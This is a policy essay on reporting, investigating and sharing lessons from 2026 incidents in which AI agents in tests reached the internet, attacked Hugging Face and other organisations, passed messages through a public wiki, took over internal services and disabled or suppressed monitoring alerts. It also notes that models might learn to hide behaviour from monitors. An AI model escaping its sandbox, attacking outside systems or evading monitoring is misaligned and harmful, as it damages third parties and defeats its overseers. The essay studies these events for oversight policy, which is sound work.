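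California's November report recommends extending the protection to contractors and former employees. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered contractors, but the later version of the bill protected only employees. Anthropic's break-ins show why contractors matter, because another company, Irregular, had provided the test environment. If someone at Irregular had spotted the open connection in April and Anthropic had ignored the warning, that person would have needed protection as much as anyone at Anthropic.

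Extending whistleblower protection to more people would achieve less if the reporting duty stayed narrow. SB 53 mainly protects reports of a serious, catastrophic danger or of a violation of the law. A company can leave most break-ins unreported without violating SB 53, so an employee who reveals one may have no protection. A wider reporting duty would solve this without changing the whistleblower section, because failing to report the break-in would then be a violation.

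Like New York's law, the federal FRONTIER Act does not protect employees who report. The omission is strange, because the draft that preceded the bill did protect AI employees, and the bill would let any member of the public submit a report. An employee could be fired for using that channel.

### How would a two-tier duty work?

California could require a developer to report any case where one of its agents affects a live outside system without permission. The developer would have to tell Cal OES and the system's owner within 48 hours of any employee or contractor having good reason to believe this had happened. By the fifth day of each month, it would also report the previous month's other serious events, including escapes from a test environment that affected nobody outside, takeovers of the developer's own systems and attempts to disable monitoring. Attacks on practice targets inside a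 test would not count.

The table applies this rule to the three best-documented cases of 2026.

| What the company learned | Report due | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents are getting onto the internet without permission (late May) | 5 June, in the monthly report | OpenAI described the incidents in training publicly in August |
| OpenAI: agents have taken over an internal service (5 July) | 5 August, in the monthly report | The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July |
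| OpenAI: its agents probably attacked Hugging Face (20 July) | 22 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |
| Anthropic: Claude broke into three organisations' systems (24 July) | 26 July | Anthropic contacted the victims it could reach on 27 July |
| OpenAI: agents are posting on DseWiki (around 21 June, on the researchers' guess) | 23 June | Volunteers made the case public on 4 September |

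In the Hugging Face case, the 48-hour notice would have added little, because OpenAI told the victim the day it made the connection. The monthly reports would have been more useful. Cal OES would have known on 5 June, five weeks before the attack, that agents were getting online without permission. From the report due on 5 July, it would also have learned that agents were passing messages and that staff had let the test continue.

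A wider duty might have required an even earlier notice. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's exposed access key to look for a file. If anyone at OpenAI noticed at the time, the company would have had to tell Hugging Face by 15 May, almost two months before the main attack.

The example also shows why the rule should put takeovers of a company's own live systems in the 48-hour tier. As drafted, the rule would have put the takeover discovered on 5 July in a report due 25 days after the attack began. Under a 48-hour deadline, Cal OES would have heard about it by 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. An official might then have asked whether it was safe to resume. OpenAI might not have listened, but it would have had to explain its decision to somebody before the attack.

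Anthropic would have missed the deadline by a day, since 26 July was a Sunday. That is minor compared with the three months in which nobody noticed the April break-ins. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would not have shortened that delay. If companies had to state in the monthly report that they had searched their test records, and how, Anthropic might have found the April break-ins by 5 May.

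The 48-hour notice would have made the most difference in the DseWiki case. If the researchers have guessed right about when OpenAI's staff found the posts, the site's owner and Cal OES would have learned of them roughly ten weeks before the public did. If Reuters is right that the company found out only some weeks before September, the owner and Cal OES would have learned in August. The company could treat thousands of linked posts as one incident, much as the EU's Code lets providers group similar incidents.

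### Would it cost too much, or discourage companies from looking?

The number of reports would probably be small. If five developers sent a total of 100 full reports a year, and each report took one person a week, the work would take each company an average of about 20 weeks of one person's time a year. This rough estimate excludes monthly searches, but computers can do much of the searching. Anthropic's July review, for example, found its six break-ins within about a day.

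Companies have fought reporting duties anyway. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that removing the incident reporting system from a bill on AI in critical infrastructure appeared to resolve the main concern of the bill's opponents, led by the trade group TechNet. The opponents were probably more worried about legal exposure than paperwork, which is another reason to limit how prosecutors and courts can use a report.

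A wider duty would still give companies a reason not to search their logs. The EU's Code partly addresses this. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must check media reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and give users, other developers and outsiders clear channels for reporting them. If OpenAI had such a channel and the DseWiki moderator had known whose agents they were, he could have told the company on 2 June. But these measures find only incidents that outsiders can see.

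OpenAI's proposal would help with the rest by making developers monitor their models during training and evaluation. The proposal doesn't commit OpenAI to anything, and The Next Web points out that the company has not said whether it will do the monitoring if California leaves the law unchanged. Anthropic's first review was a serious effort but still missed the break-in from January, so a monitoring duty also needs a standard for how thorough a search must be.

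A company that wanted fewer reports might also train its models to avoid whatever its monitors detected, and some models might learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. The number of reports would fall in either case. Legislators should therefore not reward a company for having few reports, especially if it finds much less in its own searches than outside testers do.

### Should federal law replace the state rules?

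The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would set one national standard for incident reporting, transparency and independent audits. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored it, and Democrat Lori Trahan is among the cosponsors (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Ripon Advance, 2026). Developers would report incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Trahan's office says the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena, 2026).

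Supporters of preempting state AI laws, including Representative Erin Houchin, say companies cannot follow fifty different laws. Houchin made the argument about the June draft, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that state lawmakers have stepped in on technology for two decades while Congress stalled, and that restricting them would be a "generational mistake".

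The supporters' argument is currently fairly weak for incident reporting. Only three states have incident reporting laws for frontier AI, and all three use the same definition, so a company can write one report and send it to each state by the earliest deadline. The argument would be stronger if California widened its trigger and the other two didn't, because a company would then have to tell California about events that New York and Illinois don't require it to report. This would be a nuisance, but the company could still comply with all three laws, since none forbids reporting more than the minimum.

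OpenAI prefers a middle course that it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. The Next Web quotes Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with SB 53, as saying that this sounds "kinda like normal federalism". The approach would let Congress see which definitions work before choosing one.

A federal law that sets minimum reporting duties would be safer than one that replaces state laws. Companies could file one report through a shared portal, and states could still ask for more. The FRONTIER Act's trigger is wider than SB 53's, so replacing today's state laws would improve reporting in some ways. But if California adopts a 48-hour deadline, the federal bill would lengthen it to 72 hours. The bill also lacks a clause tying its limits on states to the new federal duties, so if a court struck down only the federal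 duties, states might be unable to restore their own.

Congress is unlikely to settle this soon. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is in line to chair the committee that holds the bill (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). If the bill has not passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will join the new Congress and has promised to introduce his own AI safety legislation.

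*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that states may move faster. California's legislators could propose new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said that he will work quickly with them to put "full incident reporting" into law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says only that the state should "expand safety incident reporting", so legislators will still have to decide what triggers a report.

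## Who should investigate, and with what powers?

A report to Cal OES or the AI Office contains only what the company knows and chooses to include. To check it, an investigator has to read the company's logs and question its staff. After the attack on Hugging Face, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research did some of this work at OpenAI's invitation. Public authorities have also opened inquiries, mostly to find out whether a company broke the law.

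### The investigation at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work at its offices that evening. They planned to stay for two days. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each time, partly because they had found gaps in its data.

OpenAI decided that the investigators would study the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They could ask seven questions about that period: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged them to misbehave. OpenAI requested the last question. The answer was useful because it included the test designers' own estimate that 30–40% of the targets were impossible to break into in the required way.

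OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. The investigators also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free to read the material. That is 4% of the federal AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget, so a public investigator would struggle to pay for many inquiries like this one.

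*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists the evidence an investigator needs: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. The investigators at OpenAI had most of the logs but much less access to the system. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model that did most of the damage, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun the model to test an explanation. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they relied on OpenAI to supply the data they asked for.

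They agreed not to investigate:

- the earlier incidents in training, or the agents' takeover of more of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the security breach extended;
- how well OpenAI had investigated the attack, and whether its planned fixes would work;
- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

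These limits kept Wijk and colleagues from pursuing some promising leads. For example, one researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why so many joined the attack. The team could not follow this up because it concerned training.

The period also included the alert of 27 June, but the investigators could not assess the decision to let the test continue. They also could not check OpenAI's reason for starting the period on 26 June, which was that agents first gained administrator access to an internal software service that day. If this was the service that responders took offline on 5 July, OpenAI took nine days to discover the problem, and an outside investigator should have been able to ask why.

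Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job, but that their report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". His criticism fairly describes the terms of their work. The report is good evidence about what the agents did, but weak evidence about the company.

### How independent was it?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general account of the terms. To protect themselves, the investigators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. One cut they noted concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. OpenAI also allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100.

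The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, could not read all the material themselves in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They say they noticed no lies in its work but might not have detected any. They also found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. A better-funded investigator could have used a different company's model to check the results.

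Both main sets of evidence came from OpenAI, but Hugging Face also had its own. According to TechSpot, Hugging Face's reconstruction recovered about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July. A public investigator could demand records from the developer, the victim and any company in between, then look for differences between them.

METR also needs companies to keep giving it access. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell how the report would have differed without that pressure.

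Anthropic later offered METR wider terms for investigating its own break-ins. According to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information. The agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed. OpenAI therefore chose its narrow terms, and other companies could reasonably offer more, but Anthropic could also have offered less or nothing.

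### What can public authorities demand?

The European Commission has the clearest powers over frontier developers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and any other information needed to show that it complies. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a misleading answer. If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

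The AI Office sent its first binding requests on 29 August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. The Commission has not published the list of recipients. Its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agent incidents followed in October.

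A document request can show what staff wrote about an alert, but it is less useful for finding out what they understood at the time. The law firm's article on Mondaq describes a power to interview people and inspect premises, but that power applies to AI systems that the AI Office supervises, not to general-purpose models as such. To use it in OpenAI's case, the Commission would have to argue that the company's agents were such a system, although they were still being tested.

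Evaluating a model shows what it can do, but not why a company missed a warning. Investigators could not have evaluated OpenAI's research model unless the company restored it. A law on investigations should therefore require companies to preserve the model, its settings and the test environment, as well as the logs.

California's attorney general did not need SB 53 to investigate OpenAI. His office announced an investigation in August and served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general had already announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

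California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls this the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had strict controls. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and pay penalties. He also wants it to give up profits from the practices he considers risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

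California says OpenAI admitted during the state's investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That is more incidents than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The figure comes from one side of a lawsuit and depends on what counts as losing control. Still, a state with legal powers learned something that an invited investigation had agreed not to pursue.

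Despite those powers, Bonta says, OpenAI failed to give details of dozens of the incidents (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The state also accuses the company of stonewalling and of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety. OpenAI told NPR it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major developer had identified.

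The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating AI developers. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports emerged at the end of September that the probe was likely to escalate. An FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry, and Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. The FTC can compel documents and testimony, but it has published no findings about the incidents. It usually examines whether a company misled or unfairly harmed consumers, so it would have little reason to explain an agent's escape through a fault that deceived no consumer.

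### Why separate causes from blame?

Suppose an investigator asks the OpenAI engineer who was on call on 27 June why the test continued. The engineer might truthfully answer that alerts of this kind were common and usually harmless, and that nobody had told staff when to stop a run. An investigator looking for causes would want that answer because it suggests new rules for on-call staff and a better way of ranking alerts.

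A prosecutor could use the same answer to show that OpenAI had ignored warnings, so the company's lawyers would prepare the engineer to say as little as possible. The engineer might also need a separate lawyer, because the company could defend itself by blaming the engineer. If one office both investigates what went wrong and builds the legal case, or if investigators can pass answers to prosecutors, a sensible witness will answer every question as if a prosecutor had asked it.

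The California lawsuit shows how a company's openness can be used against it. NPR reports that the allegations draw partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cited the company's announcement in October that agents used inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited a research report the company published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Another developer's lawyers might reasonably advise against publishing similar findings.

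The lawsuit and a safety investigation should run as separate inquiries, with prosecutors barred from using what witnesses tell the safety investigators. If OpenAI misled the public, it should be held responsible, and companies that face no penalty have less reason to be careful. A subpoena can also force a company to disclose facts that it would not have volunteered even if promised protection.

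Under international aviation rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Courts and regulators can still do that in separate proceedings.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and major accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress created it in 1967 and made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one political party. The board cannot fine anyone or change a rule. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does both, which leaves the NTSB free to criticise the FAA.

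An investigation runs roughly like this:

1. The NTSB opens it because the law requires it to, without waiting for an invitation. The aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage and records.
2. The NTSB names "parties", such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union. Each sends technical staff to help collect facts under the NTSB's direction. The FAA always takes part. Lawyers and insurers may not serve as party representatives.
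3. Investigators examine evidence and interview witnesses. If someone refuses to cooperate, the NTSB can issue a subpoena.
4. The parties may submit their own conclusions, but they have no part in the NTSB's analysis. The five board members decide on the probable cause and publish a report.

The law bars anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. But the factual material that investigators collect, including many interview transcripts, usually becomes public, and lawyers can use much of it. An AI engineer interviewed on the same terms would have little confidentiality, so a board for AI would probably need to protect witnesses more strongly.

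The party system suits frontier AI because it lets investigators use a company's expertise without giving the company control of the result. In the OpenAI case, OpenAI's engineers could have explained the test, Hugging Face's engineers could have traced the break-in, and the maker of the internal software could have examined the flaw, but none of them could have removed anything from the final report.

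In return, companies see evidence early, while they may be preparing for lawsuits, and they can steer investigators towards somebody else's mistake. Researchers at the think tank RAND warned about this conflict of interest in 2000 and urged the NTSB to rely less on the parties. The problem would be worse in AI, since the developer often knows far more about its model than any other party.

The NTSB is also slow. A major investigation often takes a year or more, although a short preliminary report usually appears within weeks. Wijk and colleagues published 44 days after the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. By the time a full NTSB-style report came out, the developer might have retired the model and changed its tests. An AI board should therefore publish urgent findings early and analyze causes later.

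### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government has already tried to copy the NTSB for computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. Its members were officials from bodies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and experts from companies such as Google and Verizon. They served part-time alongside their other jobs.

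The department or the White House assigned the board an incident to review. Its members asked companies and agencies for information, and the board published its findings and recommendations. It had no subpoena power, so anyone it asked could refuse.

The board's best-known review, published in 2024, examined how Chinese hackers broke into the email accounts of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft cooperated with the review, and the board concluded that the company could have prevented the attack and that its security culture was inadequate. The board also criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the attack on its website for months and correcting it only after the board asked repeatedly.

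This kind of finding, which the terms at OpenAI ruled out, shows that a board without subpoena power can judge a company's management if the company cooperates and cannot edit the result. Microsoft had good reason to cooperate, because the government was both a victim and a very large customer. A frontier developer might feel less pressure to cooperate.

The board also had a conflict of interest. Its deputy chair worked for Google, a competitor of Microsoft, and another member took her place for that review. An AI board would find such conflicts hard to avoid, because there are so few frontier developers that almost any engineer who understood an incident at one would have worked for another, or might want to.

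In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was then investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. An earlier administration had created the board without a dedicated law, so a new one could halt its work in a day. Abolishing the NTSB would require an act of Congress, though President Trump did remove one of its members, Alvin Brown, in 2025.

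| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts an inquiry | The company | The board, as the law requires | The department or the White House |
| Power to compel evidence | None | Subpoena | None |
| Who sets the questions | The company and the investigators | The board | Government and the board |
| Company's role | Supplies data and can redact the report | Helps collect facts, but not decide the cause | Supplies information if it agrees to |
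| Protection from use in court | None | The board's report, in lawsuits for damages | None comparable to the NTSB's |
| What could end it | The company withdraws | Congress changes the law | The department dismisses the members |

Writers from the Institute for Law and AI have proposed a version of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) for AI incidents, according to Common Dreams. Investigations would open only on clear triggers and cover only the incident itself. The law would protect certain confidential information, and a single agency would take priority so that companies did not face several inquiries into the same event.

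Most of this would fit the 2026 cases well, but "keep to the incident" needs a careful definition. If the Hugging Face incident is defined as the three days of the attack, investigators would again have no access to what happened in training in May. The law should limit which events can trigger an investigation, but let investigators trace the causes as far back as they go. The priority rule could also cause problems if a state had to wait for a slow federal inquiry to finish before suing.

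### Could auditors do the work instead?

An auditor normally checks at regular intervals whether a company follows its own safety plan, whereas an investigator starts from one event and works back to its causes. The two jobs share many skills, though, and several proposals would create a supply of people who could do both. Reuters (2026) reported in July on a bipartisan bill by six House members that would require security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department.

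California has gone further, with Governor Newsom accelerating laws to create a registry of AI auditors and set standards for them, according to CalMatters. The registry comes from AB 1405, whose 2025 text required auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out audits required by state law, and let the public report misconduct. A registry makes auditors easier to find and complain about, but enrolled auditors may still want to please their clients.

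SB 813, another California bill, proposed private "independent verification organizations" that would need the state's approval. Its original version offered developers that passed their checks some protection from injury lawsuits. This combination would have been dangerous because a company would gain most from choosing the checker least likely to fail it. The experts who advised Newsom in November recommend licensing these organisations, with power to revoke the licence of any that loses its independence or technical skill.

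Revoking a licence may be too drastic in practice. If only three organisations could examine a frontier model, the state would hesitate to revoke any of their licences, and the organisations would be aware of that.

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters. Banning fees would not remove this pressure, because evaluators can evaluate very little unless developers give them access. METR, for example, is funded by donations and accepts no payment from developers, but they give it access to models and free use of them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

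The November report therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Assignment would address the pressure on auditors more directly than licensing does, because a developer could not punish a critical auditor by choosing another. But assignment alone would not stop the developer from restricting what the auditor may see and publish, so the auditor should also have a legal right of access, and the state should settle disputes over redactions.

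Companies could fairly complain if the state sent auditors who didn't understand their systems. Even Wijk and colleagues, who already knew the field well, expanded and revised their report significantly after each return visit. One remedy would be to let a developer object to an auditor for a stated reason, such as the auditor's financial interest in a rival, and have an official decide whether the objection is sound.

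Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company over a long period, would already know its systems when something went wrong. Anthropic has promised to admit them as part of its commitment to slow the pace of AI development. An evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June might have seen the alert the same day and asked why the test was still running. But after months in the same offices, an evaluator might become friendly with the staff or come to share their assumptions about which alerts matter.

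A separate METR study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving shows another limit. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that "we redacted a lot" and acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. That concern is reasonable for research methods, but a company could use the same argument to withhold details of an embarrassing security failure. Embedded evaluators should be free to report an incident to a public authority without asking the company first, and the law should protect them if they do.

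The November report proposes letting California officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain its system. Cal OES could open an inquiry after every such order. That trigger would be clear, but it would probably have led to no inquiries in the known cases from 2026, because developers stopped the agents themselves or found out after the runs had ended. Someone outside Cal OES should lead the part of any inquiry that examines the decision to order the shutdown, since the state would otherwise be investigating itself.

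### Is there enough expertise outside the companies?

Ziosi and colleagues write that frontier companies "hold much of the relevant technical expertise". By the time their report on California's law came out, one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had joined Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, had joined OpenAI. Cuéllar then welcomed the November recommendations on Anthropic's behalf. None of this suggests bad faith, but a rule that excluded everyone with a tie to a developer would exclude many of the people able to investigate incidents.

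The shortage of experts is a weaker excuse for leaving investigations to companies than it first appears, because the questions that OpenAI excluded need those experts least. An investigator needs people who know the software and the models to find out how agents passed messages through an internal software service. But an experienced accident investigator with a subpoena would be well suited to finding out who received an alert, what the instructions said and who could stop the test, even without having trained a model.

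A small public team could therefore lead investigations, borrowing technical staff as the NTSB does. It might need only a few permanent investigators if it opened three or four cases a year. The state could choose and pay licensed organisations such as METR to analyse transcripts under the team's direction, and a levy on large developers could cover the computing costs. The developer's engineers would explain their systems and correct factual errors, but the public team would decide what to ask and what to publish.

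Borrowed experts would still have to declare their interests and stay out of cases involving a recent employer. The 2025 text of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for twelve months after auditing it. The same rule would suit investigators, although it would force some to turn down lucrative offers and deter others from applying. The state would have to pay enough to make up for that. Having fewer candidates would be a real loss, but a witness at OpenAI is unlikely to speak freely to an investigator who might soon work there.

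## How could lessons reach other companies and governments?

Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, as well as Anthropic, attacked real companies in tests involving the contractor Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the developers concerned in late July, but that they disclosed their cases separately over seven weeks.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains most of what went wrong. One test asked a model to help a dishonest employee of a fictional company get into its database. Irregular's engineers had invented the company's name without noticing that it matched a real web address. They gave the model the addresses of a simulated target, and it nearly always kept to those. But the test machines were mistakenly connected to the internet, and in a handful of runs models targeted the real company.

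| Developer | When its models broke in | When it found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April in the cases it disclosed in July | 24 July, from its own records | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Meta | May | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August, from Meta |
| OpenAI | May | Late July, from Irregular | By 7 August |
| Google | May | End of July, from Irregular | 18 September, after a newspaper report |

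The May dates for Meta and OpenAI come from Constantin and may be approximate, because the article also dates Anthropic's break-ins to May. Anthropic says that it told Irregular, rather than the other way round, on 27 July.

The attack on Hugging Face was a separate case. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* correctly describes it as an internal OpenAI test, whereas the Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) links Irregular to it.

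Irregular says its customers' disclosures all concern one underlying issue. That is fair if the issue is the open connection, but Anthropic's three break-ins came from three different test scenarios. In one, Claude published a harmful software package, which had nothing to do with a matching company name. A warning about the open connection would have covered all three break-ins, including this one, which a warning to check invented names would have missed.

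### What could an earlier warning have prevented?

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the first break-in, in April, so nobody could warn Irregular's other customers. Judging from the dates, such a warning would probably have prevented the break-ins in May.

Warnings can also prompt other companies to look for similar incidents, as OpenAI's announcement of 21 July did for Anthropic. By late May, OpenAI's staff had seen agents getting online without permission. If the company had told other developers then, Anthropic might have searched about eight weeks earlier. That would have been too late to stop the April break-ins, but the victims could have replaced their stolen passwords in early June instead of late July.

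OpenAI had an even earlier sign in April. A group of its agents was supposed to complete a workbook using only local files, but one uploaded them to the public internet and sent the others a link. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company made this public on 16 September. Agents had begun using DseWiki as a message board in May. If other developers had heard about the April case, they might have started checking whether their own agents were communicating through public websites.

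The clearest missed opportunity may have been to warn the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). By 24 July Anthropic knew that Claude Mythos 5 had published a harmful package during a test. AISI was running its own hacking test on the same model, with internet access, and stopped it on 28 July after noticing an attack. A warning on 24 July might have led AISI to stop sooner. This too is an inference. Anthropic's post of 30 July doesn't mention contacting AISI, but the company may have done so privately, and some of AISI's incidents may have happened before 24 July.

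Sharing could also have helped researchers compare models. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases once it realised that the companies were real. In what appears to be the same scenario, Claude Opus 4.7 realised this in all four runs and carried on. Irregular argues that the incident reveals little about any particular model, because most frontier models could have broken into such a poorly protected site. That is a good point about hacking ability, but transcripts from all four developers would also help show which models stop when they realise that a target is real.

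### What does each recipient need?

A company that discovers a break-in may have to tell the victim, other developers and public authorities, who each need different information.

| Recipient | What it needs | How soon | What the sender can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation that the agent attacked | Which systems the agent reached and when, what it took, and whom to call | Within hours, or a day or two | How the developer built or trained the model |
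| Other developers and testers | The faulty setting, the model's behaviour and how to check for the same problem | Within days | The victim's name and any data the agent copied |
| Authorities elsewhere | The original report, how reliable it is, and what the first authority has done | Within days if the danger continues, otherwise weeks | Personal data and working attack code |

### Telling the victim

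California's SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the victim of an incident, and New York and Illinois built their laws on the same model. Data breach laws don't fill this gap well, because in the United States and the EU they mostly require the organisation that held the data to tell its customers or a regulator. An organisation can't do this if it hasn't noticed the break-in. If the AI developer says nothing, the victim's customers may not find out that someone has their data.

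Irregular said it had no evidence that any customer's systems or data had been compromised, but its customers were the AI developers, not the companies that the developers' models attacked. A professor quoted by The Record said Irregular's sentence was "probably true as intended" but that its placement could mislead readers.

Google says it made sure its three victims knew, and a spokesperson said it had also notified authorities, which it did not name, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google saw no need to tell the public because its model had done no damage. Irregular had fixed the fault by the end of July, so a public statement would not have prevented another attack through the same test. But other testers could have learned from Google's case, and they had to wait until September to hear about it.

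Developers can't always reach every victim privately. On 30 July Anthropic was still trying to reach one of its three victims. A national cybersecurity agency could help, since it often has contacts that an AI company lacks. Claude's harmful package had also run on 14 systems besides the security company's. If a developer can't identify the owners of such systems, it should publish the package's name and the hours it was online so that the owners can check for themselves.

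The victim may also need help. Hugging Face had to investigate its break-in with a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because it couldn't rely on an American one. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, makes this point in an article by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*. A developer could offer victims engineers and access to a model suited to the investigation when it notifies them of an incident.

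### Warning other developers

The main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members, which by then included Meta and Amazon, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. An unintended internet connection in a widely used test seems to fall under that agreement. Neither Irregular's account nor Anthropic's July post mentions the Forum, so it is unclear whether any warning was shared through it.

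The Forum has helped AI companies respond to a shared threat. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models by collecting the models' answers. US officials estimate that such copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year, so each company gains by sharing what it knows. But a company that warns its rivals about its own careless test embarrasses itself and may be sued, while the rivals get most of the benefit.

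Other industries use information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which the US government began encouraging in 1998. A bank under attack might send its sector's centre the address the attack came from and a sample of the malicious code. Staff there can remove the bank's name and send the warning to the other members, marked with how widely they may share it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI, focused on threats to critical infrastructure.

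Anonymity would work less well with a handful of frontier developers than with thousands of banks. But an AI centre could also include government testers, cloud companies, contractors such as Irregular and platforms such as Hugging Face, which see things that developers miss. If the moderator of DseWiki had been able to send the strange posts to such a centre on 2 June, somebody at OpenAI might have recognised them.

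Contracts may be the quickest thing to fix. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected any other clients. It had already told Google privately. Irregular later said it had timed its account to follow statements by "all relevant customers", which is hard to reconcile with Google's silence until September.

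SC Media proposes giving customers the right to learn, even months later, whether their tests ran on a faulty setup. The tester would keep a record of each test's configuration and any changes to it. The contract could also let the tester warn every customer within a day without saying who found the fault. Irregular itself wants companies to agree in advance on how to share transcripts, so that they don't have to negotiate terms during an emergency.

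### Which laws get in the way?

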